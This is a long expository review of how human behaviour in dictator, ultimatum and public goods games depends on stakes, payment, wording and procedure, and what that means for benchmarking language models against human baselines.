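A larger study suggests that very small sums may not count as real money. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, asked 1,195 people in Britain to divide £1. They gave about 42% on average, whether the researchers paid everyone, one person in ten or nobody. Another 308 people then divided £5:

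| Who received money | Average giving, £5 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% |
| One person in ten | 42.4% |
| Nobody | 41.1% |

The people in the middle row, of whom a random one in ten were paid, gave as much as those who had no chance of being paid. Paying only some participants is a common way to save money, and economists count such an experiment as incentivised. Readers therefore can't assume from that description that people behaved differently than they would have with no money at stake.

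The two online studies differ on how large a stake must be to affect behaviour, since Amir and colleagues found a large effect with only $1. The size of the stake may not be the only reason the £1 and £5 results differ, because the experiments took place four years apart and the players' average age was 32 in the first and 45 in the second.

In the £1 experiment, people with real money and people with hypothetical money gave the same amount on average, but the distributions of their choices differed. Those with hypothetical money were more likely to choose a split at or close to half, by 6 to 10 percentage points in most comparisons, and slightly less likely to give everything away. An AI that always gave half would therefore look somewhat more typical compared with the hypothetical-money group.

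Brañas-Garza and colleagues also checked whether people understand the word "hypothetical". Fewer than 30% of those who read that payments were hypothetical were sure that nobody would receive real money, compared with about 70% of those who read that the money was not real. The group told that the money was not real gave 41% of the £5, while the "hypothetical" group gave 33%. Some published averages for unpaid play may therefore include many people who thought they might be paid.

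### Larger sums change offers only a little

Larney and colleagues pooled 31 comparisons between smaller and larger stakes, all from experiments with real money, covering 3,233 participants. The larger pie was typically $100 and ten times the smaller one in ultimatum comparisons, but only $20 and 4.5 times the smaller one in dictator comparisons.

Larger stakes had almost no effect on ultimatum offers (d = 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14) and slightly reduced dictator giving (d = 0.14, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.27). Dictator gifts have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so the reduction is 3 to 4 points. Ultimatum offers vary less, so even an effect at the upper end of the interval would be about 2 points.

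The effect on dictators seems to grow with the difference in stakes. The line that best fits the 18 dictator comparisons is

d = −0.05 + 0.24 × log₁₀(larger stake / smaller stake)

If the stakes were 100 times as large, giving would fall by about 11 percentage points (d ≈ 0.44), so dictators who give 28% of $10 would give about 17% of $1,000. This is a rough guess, because the slope could be due to chance (p = 0.09) and few of the experiments used such large sums.

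Ultimatum offers may stay steady as stakes rise because two incentives offset each other. When the sum is larger, each percentage point costs the proposer more, which is a reason to offer less. A rejection also costs more, which is a reason for a cautious proposer to stay close to half. Dictators have only the first reason, because their recipients can't reject the offer. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the difference between the effects in the two games was not itself significant.

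There is less evidence on the public goods game. Larney and colleagues cite one experiment, by Kocher, Martinsson and Visser, that found no effect of larger stakes on contributions or punishment.

### Do responders still reject when the sum is very large?

The meta-analysis covers only offers. Theories of fairness make different predictions about how responders behave. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder rejects any share below α / (1 + 2α). The size of the pie doesn't appear in this formula, so someone who refuses $2 out of $10 should also refuse $2,000 out of $10,000.

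Matthew Rabin's theory of fairness, which Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe, predicts the opposite. It puts an upper limit on how much satisfaction a person can get from responding to unfair treatment, but no limit on the value of money. In a simplified version, suppose that rejecting an unfair offer is worth at most K dollars to a responder. Rejecting a share s of a pie of M dollars costs s × M, so the responder can only prefer to reject if

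s × M < K, or M < K / s

If K is $50, the responder may refuse 20% of a $100 pie but will accept 20% of any pie above $250. The responder will accept any positive share if the pie is large enough.

Testing whether higher stakes change how often people reject low offers requires many such offers, and proposers seldom make them. Suppose that one offer in ten is 20% or less, and that high stakes cut the rejection rate for these offers from 50% to 20%. An experiment with 32 pairs in each condition would produce about three low offers per condition. There might be one or two rejections at low stakes and one or none at high stakes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, a researcher would need about 40 low offers, and therefore about 400 pairs, in each condition.

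Researchers can avoid this problem by asking every responder for a minimum acceptable offer. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* (Novakova and Flegr, 2013) did so with 524 Czech biology students and imaginary sums of about $1 to $10,000. The average minimum fell from 41.9% of the smallest sum to 30.1% of the largest. A student with that last minimum would still turn down almost $3,000, which is easy to do when the money isn't real.

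*Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (Andersen et al., 2011) reports an experiment with real money in villages in north-east India. The sums to be split ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees ($0.41 to $410), and the largest was about a year's income. To get enough low offers, the experimenters told proposers in the instructions that the rational choice was to offer the smallest possible positive amount. Almost all offers were below 30% of the sum.

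Responders in an ultimatum game experiment rejected offers less often as the stakes rose. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the experiment, reports that they rejected more than a quarter of offers when the sum to be split was about a month's income, but only one of 24 when it was about a year's. Proposers offered a smaller share of larger sums, so larger shares do not explain the drop in rejections.

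List and colleagues write that rejection rates approach zero as stakes rise. That is a reasonable reading, but there were only 24 offers at the highest stakes, so the true rejection rate there could be as high as about 20%.

Evidence from more ordinary sums is mixed. Slonim and Roth had people in Slovakia split sums worth about $2, $10 or $48 over ten rounds, each with a new partner. Karagözoğlu and Urhan report that responders rejected 25.6% of offers below half with the smallest sum, 16% with the middle one and 13.6% with the largest. Inexperienced players behaved much the same whatever the stakes, but offers in the high-stakes games fell slowly as players gained experience.

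In Indonesia, however, Cameron (*Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, 1995) raised the sum to be divided to three times the average participant's monthly spending and found responders just as willing to reject an offer of a given percentage. Each of her comparisons involved only about 35 proposers, who probably made few low offers, so she may have missed a difference. It is also possible that most people accept low offers only when the sum is larger still, or that Indonesian students and Indian villagers differ.

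### A rejection rate needs a sum of money attached

A benchmark can reasonably use the same human baseline for ultimatum offers whether the amount to be split is $10 or $100. Stakes have a small effect compared with the 5 to 6 points by which true averages ordinarily vary between studies.

Rejection rates are less stable as stakes rise. The 16.2% average in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues comes from experiments with a median pie of $10. In Slovakia, responders rejected 17.1% of all offers with the smallest pie and 8.8% with the largest. Suppose an AI refuses $2 out of $10 but accepts $2,000 out of $10,000. A benchmark with one rejection rate for all pies would make the second choice look unusually submissive, although the Indian villagers' behaviour suggests that most people would accept too.

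Higher stakes also change what a selfish proposer should do. With a $10 pie, responders reject offers of 20% so often that an even split earns more on average. If 23 out of 24 responders accept, offering 20% earns about 77% of the pie on average, compared with at most 50% for an even split. A low offer could therefore be a poor choice when the pie is $10 and an excellent one when it is a year's income, so judging how well an AI understands the game requires taking the size of the pie into account.

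### Classroom games mostly without pay

MobLab lets instructors decide whether to reward their students. The economists who analysed its ultimatum games found course syllabi for only 58 of the 490 sessions. Some of these courses offered no reward, and others offered credit for taking part, course points or real money. Behaviour did not differ significantly by type of reward, but too few courses used real money to show what effect it has.

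Unpaid students gave about as much as the 28% in Engel's meta-analysis, and less than the unpaid people in the online studies, who gave 33% to 44% depending on the study and the instructions. The classroom players in Mei and colleagues' data gave 25.7% as dictators, and Novakova and Flegr's students gave 28.3% of an imaginary dollar.

Unpaid play therefore covers several conditions, each with its own average. Some students may have been competing for course points, and economics students may treat the game as an exercise in maximising a score, so subtracting 10 points from the classroom data cannot correct for the lack of payment.

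### How do language models respond to larger sums?

An AI player reads instructions about money it will never receive, but it can still respond to the dollar amounts. Two studies from 2026 test whether it responds as people do.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) ran the high-stakes design from India on ten models. Four were consistently more generous than people and two consistently less, while for the other four the comparison depended on the amount at stake. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game. Asking the models for human-like decisions generally raised their ultimatum offers.

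Only one of the ten models steadily lowered its ultimatum offers as the stakes rose, as the Indian proposers studied by List and colleagues had done. This doesn't show that the other nine behave unlike people, because the Indian proposers had just read that a minimal offer was rational, and in most other experiments offers hardly change with the stakes. A model with stable offers would match the meta-analysis by Larney and colleagues but not the Indian results.

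*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models with pies of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. It also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether its opponent was an AI or a person. It ran each combination up to 50 times. The table shows averages across all four kinds of pairing, with the Czech students' hypothetical choices for comparison. "Change" is how many percentage points the share rises or falls when the pie grows tenfold.

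| Player | Average offer | Change | Minimum acceptable offer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33% | −5 | 16% | −7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | +6 | 12% | −6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | −13 | 36% | −5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | −9 | 10% | +3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | −5 | 47% | 0 |
| Czech students | 41% | −2 | 36% | −3 |

Four of the six models lowered their offers as the pie grew, each by more than the students did. GPT-5 mini barely changed its offers, so it matches paid human proposers on the treatment effect, but it offered only 8% of the pie, 32 points below the 40% anchor.

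Offers depended strongly on the opponent, which the averages hide. When DeepSeek's model played for itself against another AI, it offered 54% of $10 but only about 6% of $10,000. Against a person, it offered half regardless of the amount. Human proposers in the published experiments nearly always faced other people, so a benchmark that leaves the opponent unspecified, or names an AI, tests the model under different conditions.

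The very high offers are also unlike anything in the human data, where even the Lamalera whalers offered an average of 58%. The models often explained them as a way to avoid rejection. Mistral, for example, recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 so that the other player would be sure to accept. People also want to avoid rejection, but an even split is nearly always accepted. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite partly explains the high offers, though they did not test this. Five of the six models they studied are small enough to run on a laptop, so the most capable systems may behave differently.

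### Are unpaid people the fairer comparison?

The case for using unpaid people as the baseline is that the AI isn't paid either. If people and models read the same text and neither is paid, payment can't explain a difference between them. The choice of baseline changes the score a lot. An AI that gives away half in the dictator game gives 17 percentage points more than the paid players in Amir and colleagues' experiment, but only 6 points more than the unpaid ones.

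Not paying the human participants makes their procedure more like the AI's, but an unpaid person and an AI are still in different situations. The person knows what it is like to need money and can try to predict what they would do with a real $10. They may also want to look generous to the researcher, or suspect that the money is real after all. An AI may have learned about the game from articles that report what paid participants did, in which case its answer would reflect paid behaviour more than unpaid behaviour.

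Whether paid or unpaid choices are the better baseline depends on the purpose. If a company uses a model to predict how employees would divide a real bonus, the right baseline is what people do with real money, even though the model isn't paid. If a psychologist wants to know whether a model interprets a written scenario as people do, unpaid choices are a sensible baseline, as long as the instructions make clear that the money isn't real.

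When an AI negotiates for a user, its choices have real consequences for the user rather than for itself. This can greatly change what the AI does. With $10 to divide with another AI, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. The usual human averages are a poor guide to what a human adviser would do, because they come from people who were dividing money for themselves.

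## How much of the result comes from the procedure and the wording?

In most dictator experiments, the dictator divides money that the experimenter has just handed over, and can only keep it or give some away. Changing either feature can greatly alter the average gift.

### What happens when dictators can also take?

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List gave both players $5 and the dictator an extra $5. In the ordinary version, dictators could give away any part of the extra $5. In two other versions, they could also take some of the other player's money.

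| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |

In the ordinary version, dictators gave an average of 27% of the additional $5, close to Engel's 28%. When they could take up to $5, they took about half of the other player's money on average.

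The share of dictators who gave something fell by half when they could also take $1. This is hard to explain if people care only about how much money each player ends up with. A dictator whose favourite division involves giving $1 should still give it, because taking $1 is even further from that division than giving nothing. A likely reason for the fall is that giving nothing is the meanest choice in the ordinary version, but a fairly decent one when the dictator could have taken money instead.

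Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator Game Giving*, also found that people give less when they can take money from the other player. According to Flage, two meta-analyses, one by Engel and one by Zhang and Ortmann, found the same.

Flage's own meta-analysis covers a version of the dictator game in which all the money starts with the recipient and the dictator decides how much to take. The possible final divisions are the same as in the ordinary game, but recipients end up with about 35.5% of the money instead of 27.5%. People seem to find taking money worse than not giving it. However, most of the individual experiments found no significant difference, and a few found that recipients get less in the taking game.

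Dictators are less generous when they can also take the recipient's money, but more generous when the same divisions are described as taking instead of giving. The change in wording alone moves the average by 8 percentage points, more than SILICA's 5-point margin for dictator giving.

### Earned money, and one role or two

People also give away less when they have earned the money. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, had some dictators earn their $10 or $40 by answering exam questions. Fewer than a fifth of the dictators who received the money as a gift kept all of it, compared with 70% to 79% of those who earned it. When the experimenters also had no way to link a choice to a person, at least 95% of the dictators who had earned their money kept all of it.

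List similarly found that when both players had worked for their money and dictators could give or take up to $5, only 6% gave anything, but most didn't take anything either. Respect for what each person has earned could explain this better than selfishness.

The usual 28% is therefore mainly an average for unearned money. It would be a poor baseline for an AI that advises people on how much of their salary to give away.

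Researchers also choose whether each participant plays one role or both. If each plays one role, a dictator who keeps all $10 leaves the recipient with $0. Researchers can collect twice as many decisions by having everyone act as a dictator towards one person and a recipient towards another. If everyone then keeps everything, everyone has $10, so a dictator who gives only to reduce inequality has no reason to give.

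Grech, Nax and Soos reanalysed Engel's data, correcting errors in the original and separating experiments in which each person played one role from those in which each person played both. A benchmark that uses Engel's overall average combines the two versions, even though they give dictators different reasons to share.

### Why do twice as many offers fail in one baseline as in another?

Procedure may also explain why rejection rates in the ultimatum game differ so much between two human baselines. Mei and colleagues calculated what people would earn if each classroom proposer were paired with a random responder from the classroom data. With $100 to divide, proposers earned $33.51 on average and responders $35.19, or $68.70 together. Both players earn nothing when an offer is rejected, so 31.3% of offers must have been rejected. In the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, responders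 rejected about 16% of offers.

The choice between these baselines can reverse a conclusion about an AI. Mei and colleagues also calculated earnings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as responders to the same classroom offers, which gives the following failure rates:

| Responder | Offers that fail | Compared with the classroom | Compared with the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.8% | 8.5 points lower | 6.6 points higher |
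| GPT-3.5 | 25.0% | 6.3 points lower | 8.8 points higher |

Both models seem more accepting than people when compared with the first baseline and less accepting when compared with the second. With only 30 sessions per model, the standard errors are about 4.4 points, so chance could account for some of these gaps. The comparison with the meta-analysis is also rough because its responders faced different offers.

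Low offers probably don't explain the high classroom failure rate. Responders earned an average of $35.19 across all offers, and 68.7% of offers succeeded, so the average successful offer was about $51. For all offers to average even $40, the failed ones would have to average about $15. That seems unlikely, especially since some offers of half also failed.

A better explanation is that the students had to state a minimum acceptable offer in advance. The most common minimum was close to $50. A student who enters $50 automatically turns down $45, but might well accept it if it were an actual offer on the screen.

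Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that rejection rates are about 13 percentage points higher when responders commit in advance, after accounting for the size of the offer and other features of the experiment. Adding 13 points to the average of 16% gives 29%, almost the classroom figure. However, only about 12 of their 75 results come from such experiments, and nine of those have no rejection rate. The estimate therefore seems to be based on about three results, and it could reflect other differences between those experiments and the rest.

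Some students may also have misunderstood the question. GPT-4 offered exactly half every time and earned $45.98 instead of $50, which means 8% of the students demanded more than half. They may have entered the amount they hoped for instead of the least they would accept. But their answers can't explain most of the gap. Even if these students turned down every offer, at least 25% of offers to the other students would still have failed.

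Random pairing could matter if different classes have different ideas of what is fair. Suppose that students in one class offer $30 and accept $25 or more, while those in another offer $50 and accept $45 or more. If students are paired within their own class, every offer succeeds. If a researcher pairs them at random across both classes, a quarter of the offers fail because a student who offers $30 is paired with one who demands at least $45.

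Real classes differ much less than this. As a rough check, suppose that offers and minimums both have a standard deviation of 20 points among individuals and 6 points among class averages. Even if classes with higher offers had correspondingly higher minimums, mixing the classes would raise the failure rate by less than 1 percentage point.

The lack of pay is harder to rule out as an explanation, because most of the students, unlike the players in the meta-analysis, were playing for imaginary money. In other classes on the same platform, responders saw the offer before deciding, and they rejected more than a fifth of offers in most regions. Asking responders to state a minimum can't explain those rejections, but low offers might, since proposers in those classes offered only about 35% on average.

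The limited evidence best supports stated minimums as the main cause. A proper test would randomly assign people to four groups, with or without pay and with or without a stated minimum. Until someone runs that test, a benchmark should at least compare an AI that states a minimum with people who also stated one.

A rejection rate also depends on the offers the responder receives. This is a particular problem when one model plays both sides. In the original version of SILICA's ultimatum game, seven of nine models never received an offer between 30 and 40 points out of 100. Bin Tareaf therefore added a test in which every model responded to the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points. Qwen3-8B accepted all of them, while Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly all of them. Researchers could give people the same offers and compare their responses directly with the models'.

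### How sensitive are AI players to wording?

Changes that would seem trivial to a person can greatly affect what a model does. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation from 85% of rounds to about 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 94% to about 54%.

The human baseline for this game is 20% to 50% cooperation. Qwen3-14B cooperates far more than that with one order and falls within the human range with the other, although the rules and payoffs are identical. A researcher who tried only the second order might conclude that the model cooperates about as much as people do. Averaging the two orders gives 56%, which is a fairer summary but describes neither result well.

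Bin Tareaf found that changes in presentation, such as the order of the actions or the layout of a character description, had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes in content, such as making the character selfish, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

Sensitivity to content isn't necessarily a fault. When Bin Tareaf described the player as self-interested, Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B went from always cooperating to never cooperating, which is a reasonable way to play that character. But Qwen3-8B's cooperation also fell by 99 points when it was asked to reason step by step, an instruction that a researcher might easily consider a neutral way to get better answers.

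In the dictator game, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) can have a large effect on the result. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with eight system prompts, including an empty one, short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" and long ones based on those of commercial chatbots. To avoid relying on a single phrasing, they wrote ten neutral versions of the game's instructions and ran each ten times.

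Most models typically chose an equal split, and the short prompts usually changed little. The long DeepSeek prompt made several models clearly more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Grok prompt had a similar effect on some models, while the Claude prompt had little effect on any. Einwiller and colleagues inconsistently list Llama both among the models that became more generous and among those that did not change significantly.

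These results matter because companies usually add long system prompts to their products, while researchers often test models with short ones. Mei and colleagues, for example, used "You are a helpful assistant" by default. A score from such a test may not apply to the chatbot people use, even if the underlying model is the same.

Smaller details can matter too. Gemini gave away much more when Einwiller and colleagues wrote the currency as "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin", but Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 split the money almost equally in nearly every version. This consistency makes their results more reliable but no closer to human behaviour, since people give away much less than half on average.

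Mei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave more in the dictator game when they asked it to explain its choice. It also gave more when they added the sentence "The game host hands you $100", which they intended to tell the model that someone was watching. But the sentence also gives the money to the dictator, while the standard instructions only ask the player to divide it, so the result doesn't show whether the model responded to being watched or to the change in ownership.

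Playing both roles also changed the models' behaviour. GPT-3.5 made higher ultimatum offers after it had played the responder, and GPT-4 demanded less as a responder after it had played the proposer. A researcher who runs several games in one conversation may therefore get different results from one who starts a new conversation for each game.

Ma found that giving a model a human identity doesn't remove this sensitivity. People are also sensitive to wording, as the taking game shows, but that effect averages 8 percentage points and plausibly arises because taking someone's money differs morally from not giving them any. The order in which a prompt lists two actions doesn't change the game. If a model's score depends on that order, the score partly measures a quirk of the prompt, and a more accurate human baseline would not help.

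### Does giving in the laboratory predict giving elsewhere?

If small changes to a game can alter people's behaviour so much, the results may say little about what people do in daily life. Levitt and List (2007) made this argument in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* They describe a person's satisfaction with an action *a* as

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

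W is the value of the money the person ends up with, and M is the moral cost or benefit of the action. Both depend on the stakes, v, but M also depends on social norms, n, and on how closely others are watching, s. Participants in a laboratory know that researchers are recording their choices, so M may matter more there than it does elsewhere. Someone who gives a stranger $3 in an experiment might therefore give nothing to one on the street.

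Colin Camerer replied that experiments are usually meant to test general principles, not to predict behaviour in one particular place. He also argued that laboratory and field results tend to agree when the two situations are closely matched. Falk and Heckman pointed out that data from outside the laboratory also depend on context. For example, how much people give to a street collector depends on the street and the collector, and may not predict how much they give at work.

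*On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) compared people's choices in several games with what the same people did in situations outside the games and with what they said they had done in the past. Choices in the games predicted both poorly.

This could be because the games measure the wrong thing, or because any single decision is a noisy measure of how generous someone is. A generous person may refuse to help on a particular day because they are late for a train. The usual formula for this problem is

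observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the outside measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose the true correlation between generosity in the game and generosity elsewhere is 0.6, and reliability is 0.5 for one game and 0.1 for one day's behaviour. The observed correlation would be only about 0.13. Averaging seven games and 14 days of behaviour would raise it to about 0.44.

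Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) ran a study much like this example. They recorded people's helpful behaviour on 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly but became much better predictors as the researchers averaged more decisions. This is good evidence against the claim that the games measure nothing real, though it doesn't show that researchers can learn much about a person from one round of a dictator game.

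It also doesn't show that the average amounts are realistic. Suppose everyone gives exactly ten times as much in the laboratory as outside. The games would perfectly predict who is more generous than whom, but the laboratory average would be ten times too high. A benchmark that uses the 28% anchor relies on the average, so a strong correlation between what people give in the laboratory and outside it would not justify treating 28% as normal human generosity.

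Ma acknowledges that the dictator game is somewhat artificial, but uses it only to compare models with people under controlled conditions. This is reasonable because the comparison doesn't require the game to resemble daily life. But a matching score doesn't show that a model will treat its users as generously as a person would. Even if games predicted human behaviour well, researchers would have to test separately whether games predict a model's behaviour, for example by comparing its choices in games with how it handles refunds or divides work among employees.

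## What is lost when human play is reduced to an average?

Dictators give 28% on average, but a typical dictator does not give that amount. In a game with $10 and whole-dollar gifts, nobody can. More than half of the dictators in Engel's meta-analysis chose one of three amounts: 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything. The other 42% must have given about 35% on average.

Contributions to a public good cluster in a similar way. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) reports a survey that asked 265 people in Hungary, mostly students, how much of an imaginary 10,000 forints they would put into a shared account. The average contribution was 54%. Exactly half was chosen by 34% of them, while 20% put in everything and 9% nothing.

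### The types behind public goods averages

An average contribution of half could come from a group in which everyone gives half, or from one in which some people give everything and others nothing. The two groups would probably behave differently in the next round. To find out what kinds of players there are, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would give depending on what others gave.

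The students played once, in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. They first chose how many tokens to contribute. Then they filled in a table showing what they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three members, in whole tokens from 0 to 20.

A die roll then selected one member of each group. That member's table determined their contribution, while the other three made their ordinary ones. For example, if those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average was 6. If the fourth member's table listed 5 tokens for an average of 6, that member gave 5, and the pot held 23. Any row could count, so students had a reason to answer every row seriously.

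| Type | Students | Pattern in the table | Average ordinary contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 (50%) | Give more when others give more | 8.4 tokens |
| Free riders | 13 (30%) | Give nothing in any row | 2.0 tokens |
| Hump-shaped | 6 (14%) | Roughly match others up to 10 tokens, then give less | 9.0 tokens |
| Other | 3 (7%) | No common pattern | 12.7 tokens |

The average ordinary contribution was 6.7 tokens, or 33.5%, well above what free riders gave but below what every other type gave. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly, and most gave somewhat less.

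Later experiments have found similar types. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications covering more than 7,000 people. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did. The shares vary somewhat between studies. *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game* classifies 53% of 96 people as conditional cooperators and 21% as free riders, while *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* reports 44% and 25%. According to FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Herrmann and Thöni found about as many conditional cooperators in Russia as in Switzerland but a different mix of the other types.

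The shares also depend on how researchers define the types. Under the 2001 rule, 80% of the Hungarian respondents were conditional cooperators. But the rule requires only that people give more when others do, so someone who always gives a fifth of what the others give also counts. In a finer classification of the same answers, 43% matched the others exactly, 17% gave at least as much and 14% gave at most as much.

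The heritability study also shows how badly an average can describe a response. When the other three players gave all 20 of their tokens, people gave 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 9.1. The largest possible standard deviation with that average is 10, which would require half of them to give everything and half to give nothing. At most about a sixth of them can have given exactly 10 tokens, so an AI that gave 10 would match the average but few of the people.

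### Why do contributions fall?

The mix of types could explain why contributions decline over repeated rounds. Suppose three players in a group of four each give the average of what the other members gave in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens each, they give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth.

Contributions can decline even without free riders, however. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), 140 students filled in the contribution table and played ten rounds in groups that changed every round. In each round, they stated how much they expected the others to give. Under the 2001 rule, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders.

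Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the ten rounds with different kinds of players, starting from the real first-round average of 8 tokens. When the simulated players gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at about 8. When they behaved partly as the students' tables said they would, contributions fell much as they had in reality. The result was similar when every player followed the same average rule:

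contribution = 0.96 + 0.425 × expected contribution of the others

Under this rule, someone who expects others to give 8 tokens gives 4.4. If everyone then expects 4.4, they give 2.8, and contributions eventually settle at about 1.7. The real decline was slower, partly because people adjusted their expectations only some of the way towards the contributions they had just seen.

A benchmark that compares only average contributions in each round can't show whether an AI responds to the other players. An AI that lowered its contribution by 2.4 percentage points a round, whatever the others did, would match the average decline in Burton-Chellew and West's data. But it would keep lowering its contribution even in a group where everyone else contributed everything, which a conditional cooperator would have no reason to do.

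Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) dispute that disappointed cooperators cause the decline. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, they argue that many players start out confused and gradually learn that they earn more by keeping their money. Most experiments show players both what others gave and what they themselves earned, so either could explain why they give less. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 Swiss participants and concluded that learning matters more than disappointment.

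Researchers also disagree about how many players are confused. Wang and colleagues made people pass a quiz before playing and reported that no more than 4% misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that, in one of the two experiments, 74% of the people who had passed the quiz still got a different comprehension question wrong.

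The types therefore describe how people respond more reliably than they explain why, so they can serve as a benchmark for behaviour but not for motives. If confusion accounts for much of what people give, an AI that understands the game perfectly could give less than people do without being more selfish.

### Three agents, three verdicts

A small example shows how much the choice of score matters when human choices cluster. Suppose that in a dictator game with $100, 40% of people give nothing, 20% give $20 and 40% give $50. The average is $24. Three AI agents play the same game:

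- Agent A always gives $24.
- Agent B always gives $50.
- Agent C picks an amount at random, with the same probabilities as the human population.

The table lists wins, ties and losses from Mei and colleagues' typicality test, which compares the AI's choice with a random person's choice by how common each is among people.

| Agent | Gap between averages | Wasserstein distance | Wins | Ties | Losses |
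|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $20.80 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B | $26 | $26 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| C | $0 | $0 | 16% | 68% | 16% |

Agent A matches the human average exactly but always loses the typicality test, because no person gives $24. Matching the human choices would mean moving 40% of Agent A's by $24, 20% by $4 and 40% by $26, an average distance of $20.80. Agent B has the worst average and the largest distance. But no human choice is more common than $50, so on the typicality test Agent B ties with people who give nothing or $50 and beats the 20% who give $20.

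Agent C wins when it gives nothing or $50 and the person gives $20, which happens in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs, and it loses equally often. The choice of score alone determines which agent ranks as most human. A and C are equally human by the gap between averages, B is the most human by typicality, and C is the most human by Wasserstein distance.

Typicality also can't distinguish generosity from selfishness here, since an agent that always gave nothing would have the same record as B. The Wasserstein distance has a different weakness. An agent that gave a random whole-dollar amount from $0 to $48 would have a distance of only about $9, less than half of A's. Yet only about 4% of its choices would be amounts that people actually give, and it would lose about 98% of its typicality comparisons.

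In this example, the best agent that always gives the same amount gives $20, the median human choice, and its distance from the human distribution is also $20. Agent C would rarely get a distance of exactly zero in practice. If it played only 30 times, chance would typically put it about $3.60 from the human distribution.

### People differ from one another, and runs differ from one another

The spread of people's choices comes from two sources, differences between people and inconsistency within each person:

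total variance = variance between people + average variance within a person

A one-off game shows only the overall distribution of choices. Two different populations could produce the distribution in the example. In the first, 40% of people always give nothing, 20% always give $20 and 40% always give $50. In the second, everyone chooses at random each time with these probabilities, as Agent C does. If both populations play again, everyone in the first repeats their choice, but only 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 36% of people in the second do.

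Real people seem to fall between these extremes. When Fischbacher and colleagues asked the students to fill in the table again after the experiment, without pay, the answers were almost identical. In the ten-round experiment, 14% of players gave nothing in any round. But how responsive players were in the table correlated only moderately (0.39) with how responsive they were in the repeated game, so the tables don't fully predict how individuals play.

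A model meant to act like one plausible person therefore need not match the spread of a population's choices. It could reasonably give $50 every time, whereas Agent C would be an implausible person, generous in one game and selfish in the next for no reason. Even a model that gives $50 by default could represent a population if the researcher can get it to play the part of many different people.

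### How narrow are AI distributions?

AI models' choices often vary much less than those of a human population. In the tests that Xie and colleagues ran on 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma every time, while 45% of people did. An early version of GPT-3.5 made relatively diverse choices and came closest to the human distributions, even though GPT-3.5 had failed the typicality test. Larger Llama and Claude models tended to make less varied choices than smaller ones.

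Raising a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word, makes its behaviour less predictable. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested five temperatures, among other settings, on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes and compared the models with people in a ten-round public goods game. Higher temperatures widened the spread of first-round contributions, but contributions still stayed flat or rose over the game at every model size, while people's declined. Added randomness can match how much people vary without reproducing the different types of player behind that variation.

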